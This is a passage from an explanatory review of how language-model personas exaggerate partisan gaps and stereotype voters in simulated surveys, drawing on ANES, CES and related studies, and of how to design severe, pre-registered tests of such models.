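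If γ were the same for both parties, the gap ratio would be 1 + 2γ. The ratios of 1.39 to 2.23 that Bang and colleagues found with newer models would correspond to a γ of about 0.2 to 0.6, mostly below the range in this test. The design probably accounts for some of the difference, because Jeoung and colleagues asked where the party stands, and a party's leaders and platform may be further from the center than its voters.

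The human data also cover many years. Nearly 35,000 partisans answered the abortion question, far more than any single ANES survey interviews, and some would have answered when the parties were much closer. A model that accurately described today's parties would seem to exaggerate their differences when compared with the average across those years. Human respondents had an advantage over the models because they placed the parties as they stood at the time.

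Comparing two questions gives more direct evidence for the representativeness account. When Republicans placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, their most common answer was also their most representative one, and the largest error by any of four models was 0.89 points. On defense spending, where the two answers differ, the largest error was 2.01 points, and all four models placed Republicans further to the right of their true average than on the first question. The account predicts this pattern, but two questions are limited evidence.

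Changing the temperature did not help. At temperatures from 0 to 2, GPT-4 placed Democrats about 1.4 to 1.5 points too far left and Republicans about half a point too far right. Warning the model about the heuristic had more effect. This was measured by dividing the representativeness of each party's most distinctive answer by the share of real members who gave it. For GPT-4, the result fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, compared with 18 in the human data. But the measure depends on a single answer, so the improvement doesn't establish that the party gap became more accurate.

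### What people believe about the other party

Models learn from text written by people, who also misjudge their political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Participants answered for themselves and then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer.

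Democrats underestimated how much Republicans cared about the environment by 1.49 standard deviations. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican mildly supported them. Republicans misjudged Democrats by only 0.24 standard deviations.

The team then gave the same six questions to GPT-4o and prompted it to answer as a typical member of each party. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores mean more concern for the environment.

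| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.15 | 3.73 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 4.58 | 3.08 | 1.49 |

The synthetic gap is about three and a half times the human one. Real Republicans mildly supported green products, while the synthetic Republican was almost neutral. The prompt named only the party and left out the other details an ordinary persona includes, which may have encouraged a stereotype.

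Even so, the synthetic Republican was closer to real Republicans than Democrats' guesses were, and Democrats estimated Republican views more accurately after talking to it for ten minutes. In the ANES test, by contrast, models exaggerated more than people did. The two results may be compatible, because ANES asks people to place both parties, including their own, and Republicans in the newer study were quite accurate about Democrats. An average over all these guesses would be more accurate than Democrats' guesses about Republicans alone.

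Human exaggeration is a plausible source of the models' exaggeration, but neither study traced a model's answers to its training text. The two may also differ. Shor, Kennedy and Austin cite work by Blatz and Mercier in which people overestimated how extreme their opponents were but underestimated how certain those opponents were, whereas models tend to make partisans seem both too extreme and too certain.

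### Reliance on the party label

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had models take the roles of the more than 17,000 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and answer 30 of its policy questions. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its summary says 18 models were used, but its tables list about 30.

Shor and colleagues ran regressions on the real answers and then on the synthetic ones to estimate how strongly party, race, age and other traits predicted each answer. The models relied heavily on party for every issue. There was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. The researchers conclude that the models mostly inferred people's opinions from partisan stereotypes.

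The table shows the typical (median) error across the 30 questions for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Topline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 19.0 |

Every model in the draft had larger errors among Republicans than among Democrats. The toplines hide much of this difference, partly because the sample contained 7,701 Democrats and only 4,804 Republicans, which gave errors among Republicans less weight.

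Shor and colleagues combined each respondent's 30 answers into one left-right score to test whether the models exaggerated the gap between the parties. In 26 of 27 models, synthetic Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones, and in 22 the gap was more than twice the real one. Such scores also become more extreme when a person's answers are more consistent, so some of the excess probably comes from personas that take their party's position on every issue.

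Party is the best single clue to an American's policy views, so a good forecaster would rely on it too. Chapala and colleagues provide a way to judge how much reliance is reasonable. For each trait in their ANES personas, they measured how much real groups (for example, men and women) differed in their answers, and how much of that difference GPT-4.1-mini reproduced. The two columns below would match if the model answered exactly as people do. The units are Jensen-Shannon divergence, where 0 means identical answers.

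| Trait | Difference between real groups | Difference reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Party | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Church attendance | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Race | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The model reproduced about four-fifths of the difference between party groups, but almost none of the difference by race or church attendance. Real respondents also differ far less by these traits than by party, so a model that ignored them would lose little accuracy in the topline.

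However, the design exaggerates the weakness on race. Chapala and colleagues drew each trait separately, so their Black personas were no more likely to be Democrats than their white ones. Real Black Americans are much more likely to be Democrats than white Americans are, which accounts for part of the difference in opinion between races.

They also removed traits from the personas to see how much worse the results became. With all eight traits, the average divergence from the real answers was 0.090. Leaving out ideology barely changed it (0.098), but leaving out party as well roughly doubled it to 0.186. With no description at all, it was 0.265. Including party without ideology can therefore provide most of the accuracy gained from including both.

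A researcher can test whether a model gives the party label too much weight by changing only the party in each persona and asking the questions again. The label has too much weight if the answers change by more than the difference between real Democrats and Republicans who are otherwise similar.

### People who don't fit the stereotype

A model that relies on party should make the most errors about people whose other traits point the opposite way, such as Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5. The model got the majority position right on 80% of the issues for Republicans overall, but on only 50% for Black Republicans, which is no better than chance.

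They conclude that models can't represent rare groups, but their other figures support this less strongly. The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (26.9 points) than for all Republicans (29.5 points). If Black Republicans are more evenly divided, a moderate error is more likely to put the majority on the wrong side. The sample also included only 121 Black Republicans, so when their opinion is close to even, the survey itself could show the wrong majority.

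The evidence is clearer for Black Democrats, because there were 1,682 of them. The average error for this group was 20.8 points, compared with 16.5 for white Democrats. Stereotypes can therefore cause larger errors even for people whose party fits the stereotype.

### Changing the order of the facts

If a model represented each person consistently, its answers shouldn't depend on whether the prompt mentions age before or after party. Shor and colleagues tested this by shuffling the order of the facts in 200 personas 100 times and having GPT-3.5 answer all 30 questions each time. On 13 questions, the highest and lowest toplines were at least 10 points apart. The widest range was on allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where support ranged from 21% to 41%.

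These ranges show the most extreme results out of 100, so a typical change was much smaller. The standard deviation was between 1.3 and 4.0 points, depending on the question. Some of that could be randomness in the model's answers, which would appear even if the order stayed the same. For the question with the widest range, independent random answers from 200 personas would have a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points, and the actual figure was 4.0. Randomness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the variation on that question, but it could account for the variation on most of the others.

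The test also measured toplines rather than party gaps, and the gaps might stay the same when the order changes. A researcher checking whether a gap is stable should calculate it for each order and repeat one order several times for comparison.

Reordering matters more when someone tries several prompts and reports the best one. Changes that add no information can shift the results by a few points, so one version may match the reference survey by luck.

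### Separating recall from inference

Well-known party gaps appear often in training text, so a model could reproduce one from a memorised published figure even if it could not predict either party's views on a new issue.

Shor and colleagues chose the 2021 survey because it was the last one they could be reasonably sure was old enough to be in every model's training data. Even so, typical errors among Republicans were 19 to 34 points, so the models clearly had not memorized the detailed tables. They may still have learned widely reported toplines and the parties' general positions, which would fit the smaller topline errors.

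The usual way to rule out recall is to ask about something that happened after the model's training data ended. A careful test would work as follows:

1. Choose a model with a known training cutoff, and turn off web search.
2. Write questions that no pollster asked before that date.
3. Generate the synthetic answers and store them before the human results are available.
4. Ask some familiar questions in the same survey, and compare the errors on familiar and new questions.

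Testing a model against a recent survey does not rule out memorisation unless the questions are also new, because party gaps on old issues change slowly. Republican support for legal abortion fell by only five points between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, so a model that repeated the 2024 figure would be close to the 2026 result without predicting the change.

New questions are often about unfamiliar subjects, so a model may do badly on them because it lacks information, even if it can reason well about people. The THESEUS error on the strike in Venezuela is an example, because people could have heard about the strike but the model could not. A fairer test would be a question that explains a new proposal in full, so that people and the model start with the same facts.

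The zoning question that GPT-4o-mini got backwards came close to this, because Verasight wanted a question outside the models' training data. After a second round of tests, Verasight concluded in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* that synthetic data could approximate the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones.

Recalling published polls would produce this pattern, but so would stereotyping. Trump's approval divides the parties sharply, so a model that knows only a persona's party can guess the answer. Party is a much weaker clue to views on zoning. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need new questions that sharply divide the parties. If models do well on those, they are probably applying what they know about the parties, since they have no published result to repeat.

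### The 2026 Senate elections

Elections offer a test of this kind because nobody knows the result in advance. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted well how individuals voted in 2020, although it had not seen the result. Verasight tested GPT-6 on 14 Senate races in 2026 and stored its forecasts five weeks before Election Day.

It drew the personas from a detailed model of each state's population, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's party identification figures. It compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

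| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the synthetic error was a lean in the same direction in every state. Removing that lean leaves a typical error of about 6.0 points (√(8.3² − 5.7²)), compared with 5.1 for the polls, so the synthetic forecasts captured the differences between states almost as well as the polls did. The polls picked one more winner correctly, but with only 14 races it is hard to be sure which method would do better next time.

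The model could not have recalled the results, but a plausible forecast didn't require much knowledge of voters. The personas included a party and a 2024 vote, and most people vote for the same party again. A rule that repeated each persona's last vote would also have produced a plausible forecast, and comparing the model with that rule would show what the model added.

The largest errors were among young people, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. Party and past vote are least useful for predicting these groups' opinions, so the result is consistent with the model relying on partisan cues.

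The test is limited evidence about party gaps on issues, because choosing between a Democrat and a Republican is the most partisan question a survey can include. A model that handles it well may still be wrong about either party's views on immigration or welfare. Verasight also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before that survey's results came out, which should allow a better test.

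### Training toward approved answers

People sometimes tell pollsters what sounds acceptable instead of what they think, a tendency called social desirability bias. Language models may do something similar because developers train them to avoid offensive or prejudiced statements. This training makes sense for a chatbot, but some survey respondents hold the views it discourages.

Chapala and colleagues looked for a bias toward socially approved answers in two versions of Llama 3.1 and in GPT-4.1-mini, using questions from the 2020 ANES. For nine questions, they identified the most socially approved answer, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance. They then measured how much more each model leaned toward that answer than real people did, on a scale from −1 to 1. Where the answers have no natural order, a score of 0.20 means that the model chose the approved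 answer 20 percentage points more often than people did.

All three models leaned toward approved answers on average, with scores of 0.12 to 0.22. GPT-4.1-mini's lean was largest on racial diversity (0.43) and smaller on health insurance (0.20) and gun regulation (0.05).

This bias is hard to tell from a political one because the approved answer was also the more left-leaning answer on all nine questions. Drug addiction and gender roles are better tests, since left and right differ little on them. GPT-4.1-mini leaned strongly toward the approved answer on drug addiction (0.30) but slightly away from it on gender roles (−0.05). The study also tested only models that had already gone through this kind of training. Comparing them with versions that had not would show whether the training was responsible.

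The bias can distort party gaps because it affects some personas more than others. On the questions about diversity, refugees and income inequality, GPT-4.1-mini leaned toward the approved answer in every party group. Chapala and colleagues don't give the size of the original errors by party, but they report what changed when they reworded the questions to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think.

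On racial diversity, the rewording reduced the lean by 0.39 among conservative personas, so their original lean must have been at least that large. It reduced the lean by only 0.02 among liberal personas. There was less lean to remove among liberals because many of them really do give the approved answer.

Averaged over the nine questions, the rewording brought answers closer to real ones for independents, Republican leaners and weak Republicans, and made almost no difference for Democrats. It made the match worse for strong Republicans, especially on guns. The new wording may have weakened the tendency to give approved answers, which made the stereotype of a strong Republican more visible.

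This would mean that stereotyping and social desirability had been partly canceling out. Together, they can even make the synthetic gap match the real gap between the parties exactly. In an invented example, 75% of real Democrats and 35% of real Republicans support a policy that sounds socially acceptable. Stereotyping moves the synthetic figures to 85% and 25%, widening the gap from 40 points to 60. Social desirability then adds 5 points among Democrats and 25 among Republicans. The final figures are 90% and 50%, so the gap is 40 points again, although support is 15 points too high in both parties.

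Asking for honesty doesn't solve the problem. When Chapala and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini that there were no correct answers and that nobody would judge it, its answers moved further from the real ones. Changing the wording to "this respondent" worked better, but it reliably reduced the lean only for the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini.

### Whether richer personal data removes stereotypes

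If models rely on stereotypes because they know too little about each person, giving them more information should help. Digital twins, which may use hundreds of a person's earlier answers, are a good test of this.

Giving a model personal data about the individual it simulates has not eliminated stereotyping in tests so far. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), these "digital twins" were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the data, which gives much the same answer for everyone. Five distortions remained, including stereotyping, ideological bias and too little difference between individuals. Pew's 2026 test of digital twins also found exaggerated differences between groups.

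One explanation is that the model gives too much weight to a few familiar labels, even when the prompt contains better evidence. If a twin's profile includes "Republican" and 500 earlier answers, the party may largely determine the response to a political question. The earlier answers may also cover unrelated subjects, such as shopping habits or personality scores, which reveal little about someone's views on immigration.

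Interviews are the main exception. In the study by Park and colleagues, using interviews made the model's accuracy more even across ideological groups. People can explain in an interview why they disagree with their party, while a list of survey answers usually shows only that they disagree.

Researchers could test the effect of the party label by building each twin twice, once with the person's party and once without it, and removing any earlier answers that reveal the party directly. If the gap between synthetic Democrats and Republicans stays close to the human gap without the label, the model must be getting useful information from the rest of the profile. If the gap is accurate only with the label, the personal data add little to what a short persona provides.

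## Choosing test issues that a party stereotype would get wrong

A simple rule can pass the usual party check without a language model. Giving every Democrat the liberal answer and every Republican the conservative one gets the direction of the party gap right on abortion, guns, immigration and welfare. Comparing the sizes of the gaps would expose this rule, because its gaps are all 100 points. A softer version is harder to detect. If 85% of each party gives its own side's answer on every question, every gap is 70 points. This version contains no information about guns or abortion, but its gaps are within 7 points of Gallup's for supporting stricter gun laws and for calling oneself "pro-choice".

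Researchers often test these four issues because the data are easy to get. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 tests of language models, found that developers frequently took tasks from existing sources without making sure the tasks represented what the test was meant to measure. A party check needs some questions on which real partisans' answers differ from the stereotype.

### Severe tests

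The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this problem. According to Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2019), a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2019), the opening chapter of her book on statistics, Mayo calls it "bad evidence, no test" when the data agree with a claim but the method was almost certain to produce agreement whether or not the claim was true.

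Mayo stresses in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) that severity depends on the claim as well as the test. Getting the direction right on four issues is decent evidence that a model responds to the party label, because a model whose answers didn't depend on the label would probably get at least one wrong. It is very poor evidence that the model encodes what Republicans think about guns, because the 85% rule would get the same score.

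Before testing any model, a researcher can use this idea to check a list of issues by scoring two deliberately bad respondents. One follows the 85% rule, and the other ignores party and gives Democrats and Republicans the same answers. On stricter gun laws, the human gap is 64 points, and the 85% rule comes close with a gap of 70. On universal background checks, the human gap is little more than 10 points, and the respondent that ignores party comes close with a gap of 0. If the researcher accepts errors of up to 15 points, each bad respondent passes on one question and fails on the other. A model can pass on both only if it produces different party gaps for the two questions.

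### Pairing topics that divide groups with topics that don't

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) used such a pairing to test models before anyone pays for a large human survey. They studied gaps between men and women rather than between parties.

Their task came from fact-checking. A model read a claim and rated from 1 to 6 how likely it was to harm some demographic groups more than others, answering once as a man and once as a woman. The 160 claims covered ten topics. Based on earlier research, the team expected a gender gap on claims about abortion, but none on statements such as "A circle is round", which they had included to check that human raters were paying attention.

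The team tested nine models released between 2023 and 2025. For each topic, they used a t-test to decide whether the average gap between women's and men's ratings differed from zero. A model met both expectations if it showed a gap on abortion and none on the obvious statements. The table shows the women's average rating minus the men's.

| Model | Obvious statements | Abortion | Expectation missed |
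|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.45 | 3.42 | Obvious statements |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.36 | 2.05 | Obvious statements |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.72 | 2.37 | Obvious statements |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | Abortion |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.43 | Obvious statements |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | −0.10 | Both |
| Llama 3 | −0.29 | 0.13 | Obvious statements |
| Mistral Large | 0.03 | 0.53 | Abortion |
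| Titan | 0.33 | 0.61 | Obvious statements |

No model met both expectations. Seven of the nine produced a gender gap on statements that nobody disputes. For example, the last GPT-3.5 version rated the harm of "Diamonds are very expensive" as 1 when answering as a man and 3.14 when answering as a woman, according to a 2025 version of the paper by Neumann and colleagues.

The pass mark was statistical significance, which is a weak standard because it ignores the size of the gap. GPT-4.1 failed on the obvious statements with a gap of 0.12 on a six-point scale. Its abortion gap of 0.43 passed, though the gap among human raters was about 1.8. Synthetic answers are also cheap, so a researcher can collect enough of them to make almost any gap significant. The human gap is only a rough guide, since all 1,592 human ratings came from 27 people.

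Still, a model's gaps on the clear-cut topics gave some indication of its errors on the others. Models with large gaps there, mainly the GPT-3.5 versions, also tended to exaggerate gender differences on subjects such as entertainment and climate. Most of the newer models had small gaps on abortion and understated the human differences on claims about immigration, Black Americans and LGBTQ issues. This is the best argument for the method, because a team with no human data could have predicted the direction of the errors. But the evidence comes from nine models, three of which are versions of the same one.

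### The average person must fall between the groups

Neumann and colleagues' other check needs no human data or expectations. They asked each model to rate the claims a third time, as an average or neutral person. If men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, a population of men and women can't average 5.

The weaker form of this check requires only that the average person's rating fall between the two groups' ratings on most claims about a topic. The stronger form looks for a fixed population. Write q for the share of men in it:

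average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

If q is 0.4 on one abortion claim, then 0.4 should also reproduce the average on the other abortion claims. Otherwise the "average person" belongs to a different population for each claim.

A model's ratings vary from run to run, so the team used a bootstrap, redrawing the ratings at random 10,000 times, to decide whether a miss could be due to chance. For the stronger check, it tried values of q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each value, it mixed the men's and women's ratings in that proportion and measured how far the average would stray by chance. It kept a value of q if the real average strayed no further than that.

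The team ran the check on six of the models, using four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average person, for 96 combinations in all. Only 12 gave results compatible with the average falling between the groups on at least 80% of the claims, and only 2 did so for at least 90%. A fixed reference population was possible in 19 of the 96.

Some of these failures may be less serious than they sound. When a model gives men and women nearly the same rating, a small difference can produce an extreme q. If women average 4.0, men 3.9 and the average person 4.2, the average person's rating is only 0.2 points above the women's, but q is −2. The newer models often had such narrow gender gaps.

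Passing one check didn't guarantee passing the other. After the team trained GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, it met every expectation about gender gaps on the remaining claims, but it passed the weaker average-person check at 19% of the thresholds tried, down from 44% with ordinary prompts.

### Adapting the design to party

Neumann and colleagues tested only gender, so a party version is an adaptation that researchers would still have to try out. The steps would be:

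1. Find questions with recent figures for both parties, and copy the wording and the definition of party.
2. Choose some questions that divide the parties sharply and some that barely divide them.
3. Put every question to the same personas, one question per request, so that one answer can't influence the next.
4. Ask the model to answer as an average American too.
5. Compare each synthetic gap with a range of acceptable sizes, instead of testing whether it differs from zero.

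The last step matters more for party than for gender because human respondents differ much more by party. The team chose its divisive topics partly from the 2020 ANES, in which 51% of women and 43% of men said they would be upset if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights. On immigration policy, men and women differed by less than 4 points on every option. When differences are that small, it is notable if a model shows any gender gap in the right direction. Almost any model will show a party gap on abortion, so the test has to rely more on questions that barely divide the parties.

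The average-person check can be stricter for party because surveys measure each group's size. Counting leaners, about 48% of adults are Democrats, 43% Republicans and 10% pure independents in Pew's 2026 figures. If synthetic support for a policy is 80%, 30% and 50% in those groups, the average American's support should be about 56%. Checking only that it falls between 30% and 80% would be a weak test.

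This check can't detect stereotyping, because the average can be near 50% even when each party is unanimous and the two take opposite sides. It is useful only for finding internally inconsistent samples.

### Five kinds of test item

The items below differ in what they would reveal about a model. The human figures come from the surveys described earlier.

| Kind of item | Example | Faithful model | Stereotyping model |
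|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | Stricter laws on gun sales | Gap near 64 points, with about a quarter of Republicans in favor | Almost no Republicans in favor, or the same gap as on every other issue |
| Small gap | Universal background checks | Large majorities of both parties in favor | Most Republicans opposed |
| Wording pair | "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" | More people in both parties say "too much" about "welfare" | Each party gives the same answer to both |
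| Past year | Legal abortion in the 1970s, 2007 and 2026 | Little or no gap, then 24 points, then 48 | Today's gap every time |
| Group within a party | Republicans who favor legal abortion | The mix of other opinions that such people have in surveys | Standard Republican answers, or Democratic answers to everything |

Questions on which the parties differ widely mainly help detect broken prompts and models whose answers don't vary by party. They can expose a stereotype only if the researcher sets both a lower and an upper limit on the party gap in the model's answers.

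On small-gap items, the researcher should show that the gap is below a set limit. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small synthetic sample could hide a large gap. Suppose the limit is 20 points, and 92% of 500 synthetic Democrats and 80% of 500 synthetic Republicans support background checks. The gap is 12 points with a margin of error of about 4, so it is under the limit even at the high end of that margin. Some small-gap items should be policies that both parties reject or that split both parties evenly. Otherwise, a model that agrees with every proposal would pass them all.

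A wording pair needs human answers to both versions. The welfare questions have them, but the "this respondent" rewording that Chapala and colleagues used does not, because nobody asked real people that version. A researcher should give each version to a separate half of the personas, as surveys do, and calculate the difference in answers within each party.

A model can also react too much to wording. Bang and colleagues used language model personas to repeat an experiment in which people read a news story about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then gave their views on federal spending. The pattern of effects across topics was similar for people and Qwen's ordinary personas (a correlation of 0.85). But reading a story shifted views on the matching kind of spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations for people and 0.64 for the personas. A wording pair therefore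 needs a maximum acceptable shift as well as a minimum.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, applied the same logic to whole briefings. In 2019, 526 registered voters discussed policy at an event called America in One Room and answered surveys before and after. Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each voter and gave the models the same balanced briefing materials. They compared the voters' changes with the personas' on five statements about supporters of the other party, rated from 0 to 10.

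People became 0.21 points less hostile. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, with increases among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Those from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did, while DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. A model can therefore give believable partisan answers and still misrepresent how partisans respond to new information.

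The comparison is not quite fair, because the voters also met their opponents in person and the models only read. In a control experiment, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile after a briefing about pasta, gardening or chess, so much of Gemini's 1.36-point shift may have had nothing to do with the policy arguments. Anyone testing a model's reaction to a text should also test an irrelevant text of the same length.

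When a question comes from a past year, the prompt has to state the date. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) gives an example from Singapore whose prompt begins by saying that it is 2020 and that a researcher has come to ask about the person's values. Personas for a 1970s abortion question should be modeled on people who answered the GSS then, because the parties had different members. A model could have learned the well-known history of the abortion gap from its training text, so less famous trends make better tests.

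Questions about groups within a party are probably the hardest for a stereotype to get right. The researcher adds one real answer to the persona, such as support for legal abortion, and asks the model about other issues. Such people are fairly common. If 36% of the 930 Republicans in a survey favor legal abortion, that group has about 330 people, enough to estimate its views on guns to within about 5 points.

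Older models had trouble writing as people who don't fit a political stereotype. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked seven models to write statements as people whose opinion either fitted their politics or did not, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. The statements supported the assigned opinion 92.5% of the time when it fitted and 75.9% when it didn't, even though the prompt stated the opinion outright. Some statements took the stereotypical side instead. Among real Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

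The models Liu and colleagues tested are long out of date, but newer ones still rely too heavily on party. In the samples Bang and colleagues generated in 2026, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people.

### Expectations that are wrong or out of date

Neumann and colleagues used their own expertise to choose topics that should divide men and women. Doing the same for parties is risky because people who follow politics also hold stereotypes about them. When Lira Luttges and colleagues asked about green products, Democrats guessed that the average Republican would score 2.16 out of 5. A Democratic researcher who trusted this guess would expect a party gap of about 2 points, but the real gap is 0.42. The researcher would then fail an accurate model and pass one that reproduces the stereotype.

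People make the same mistake about political views as about shopping. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), Democrats and Republicans guessed how much a typical member of the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, they overestimated this support on every question.

The remedy is to take expectations from surveys instead of intuition. Neumann and colleagues' method is meant for teams without human data, so this would defeat its purpose, but party figures for many questions are free. Where no figures exist, researchers from both parties could write down their expectations separately and drop any question on which they disagree. This wouldn't remove a misperception that both sides share. Once a survey has corrected a misperception, the question becomes an excellent test of whether a model reproduces a small party gap. For example, a model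 that has absorbed the popular view of Republicans will get the gap on green products wrong.

Expected party gaps also go out of date. A researcher who took the abortion gap from Pew's 2007 survey would expect a gap half the size of today's. Small gaps are especially likely to change, because an issue can divide the parties quickly once their leaders take sides. Researchers should record the survey date for each expected gap and replace any item if the latest surveys disagree about whether its gap is small.

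### Predictions and thresholds set in advance

Choosing items carefully does little good if the researcher has already seen the results. Suppose that, by luck, a stereotyping model comes close to the human gap on a quarter of small-gap questions. A researcher who tries 40 of these questions will almost certainly find five on which the model does well, and could publish those five as a perfect score.

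Mayo describes a real case of this kind, in which researchers at Duke University claimed to predict which cancer treatment would work for each patient. More than 100 people signed up for trials between 2007 and 2010. According to a student who raised concerns, the team had removed over half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best. When outside researchers kept the test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

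In Mayo's account, a result found by searching in this way is weak evidence even if the claim turns out to be true. For the same reason, *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* advises researchers who compare an effect between groups to name the groups before the analysis and to correct for the number of comparisons. For a party check, the plan should be public before the model answers anything, and should include:

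- the exact questions, the answer to count and the date and source of the human figures;
- the model version, prompt, temperature and number of personas;
- the answers expected from a faithful model and from a stereotyping one;
- the range of results that counts as a pass on each item, and how many items the model must pass;
- what to do with refusals and unreadable answers.

The plan should include the model version because updates can change the answers. The ratings Neumann and colleagues got for men on abortion claims shifted by 1.25 points on the six-point scale between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5.

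The ranges have to be wide enough to allow for disagreement between human surveys but narrow enough that the two deliberately bad respondents fail. A plan might accept a gap of 50 to 75 points on stricter gun laws and one below 20 points on background checks. The 85% rule would pass on gun laws but fail on background checks, where its 70-point gap is far over the limit.

Rubin (2025) argues that publishing a plan does not help readers judge the severity of a test if researchers are allowed to depart from it, because each departure raises the chance of a false pass by an unknown amount. This is a fair objection, since language models often behave unexpectedly, for example by refusing to answer as a Republican. Trying out the prompts first on questions outside the test should prevent most of these surprises. If researchers still have to change something, they should publish the results under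 both the original and the new rules, and not count a model as passing the planned test if it passes only under the new ones.

A researcher who rewrites the prompt after a failed test needs new items for the next one, because the old items have already influenced the prompt. It therefore makes sense to write extra items before the first test and keep some of them unpublished, which also keeps them out of later models' training data.

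## What four or ten issues can establish

Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 synthetic respondents and compares their party gaps with real ones on abortion, guns, immigration and welfare. The researcher has a sample of only four issues for judging how well the model does on political issues in general. The 10,000 answers about guns estimate the synthetic gap on guns very precisely, but together they are only one test of whether the model gets an issue right.

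In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions as each of 1,271 people from the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey. They registered the predictions before 1,161 residents answered the same questions in 2026. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the human one, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.90. The interval is wide because there were only 22 questions. More respondents would hardly have narrowed it, since two random halves of the human sample already ranked the questions almost identically (a correlation of 0.98).

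### Two sources of error

A researcher who wants to know whether a model tends to exaggerate party gaps can average the gap error, S − H, over all the issues tested. Write τ (tau) for the standard deviation of the model's true errors from one issue to another, n for the number of issues, and m for the number of people surveyed in each party. If the synthetic sample is large enough to ignore its own random error, the standard error of the average is

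SE = √[ τ²/n + v/(n × m) ]

where v = p_D(1 − p_D) + p_R(1 − p_R). The first term comes from differences between issues and shrinks only when the researcher adds issues. The second comes from sampling people and also shrinks when more of them answer.

The table uses an invented τ of 15 points, and shares of 80% and 40% in the two parties.

| Issues | People per party | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
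|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 7.6 | 24 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 7.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 500 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 40 | 500 | 2.4 | 5 |

Surveying a hundred times as many people makes almost no difference to the margin, but going from four issues to ten cuts it by more than half. The margin falls faster than the standard error because the researcher also has to estimate τ from the same few errors. The margin is therefore 3.2 standard errors with four issues and 2.3 with ten, instead of the usual 1.96.

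The formula treats the sampling errors on different issues as independent. But the same people usually answer all the questions, so a sample with unusually moderate Republicans would affect several gaps at once.

### More personas, more runs and more models

Synthetic answers are cheap, so it is easy to collect enough of them to report a misleadingly small margin of error. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question with a true share of 40% and a synthetic share of 60%. With a few synthetic answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%. By about 18 answers it no longer does, and with 1,000 answers a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 57% to 63%.

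In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, researchers generated 30 synthetic versions of each of 2,012 people in Singapore, or 60,360 respondents for each of two prompting methods. They all answered the same 27 questions, so the study has at most 27 cases for judging how accuracy varies between questions. Adding personas doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. In THESEUS, Verasight increased its sample tenfold with almost no effect.

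Repeating the whole procedure shows whether the results are stable, but not whether they are right. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr on plant-based alternatives to meat. They gave people the same survey in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The most stable method first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample. Its results passed 86% of the checks for consistency between waves, compared with 87% for the human results. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. Similarly, a synthetic party gap of 70 points may recur every week and still be 30 points too wide.

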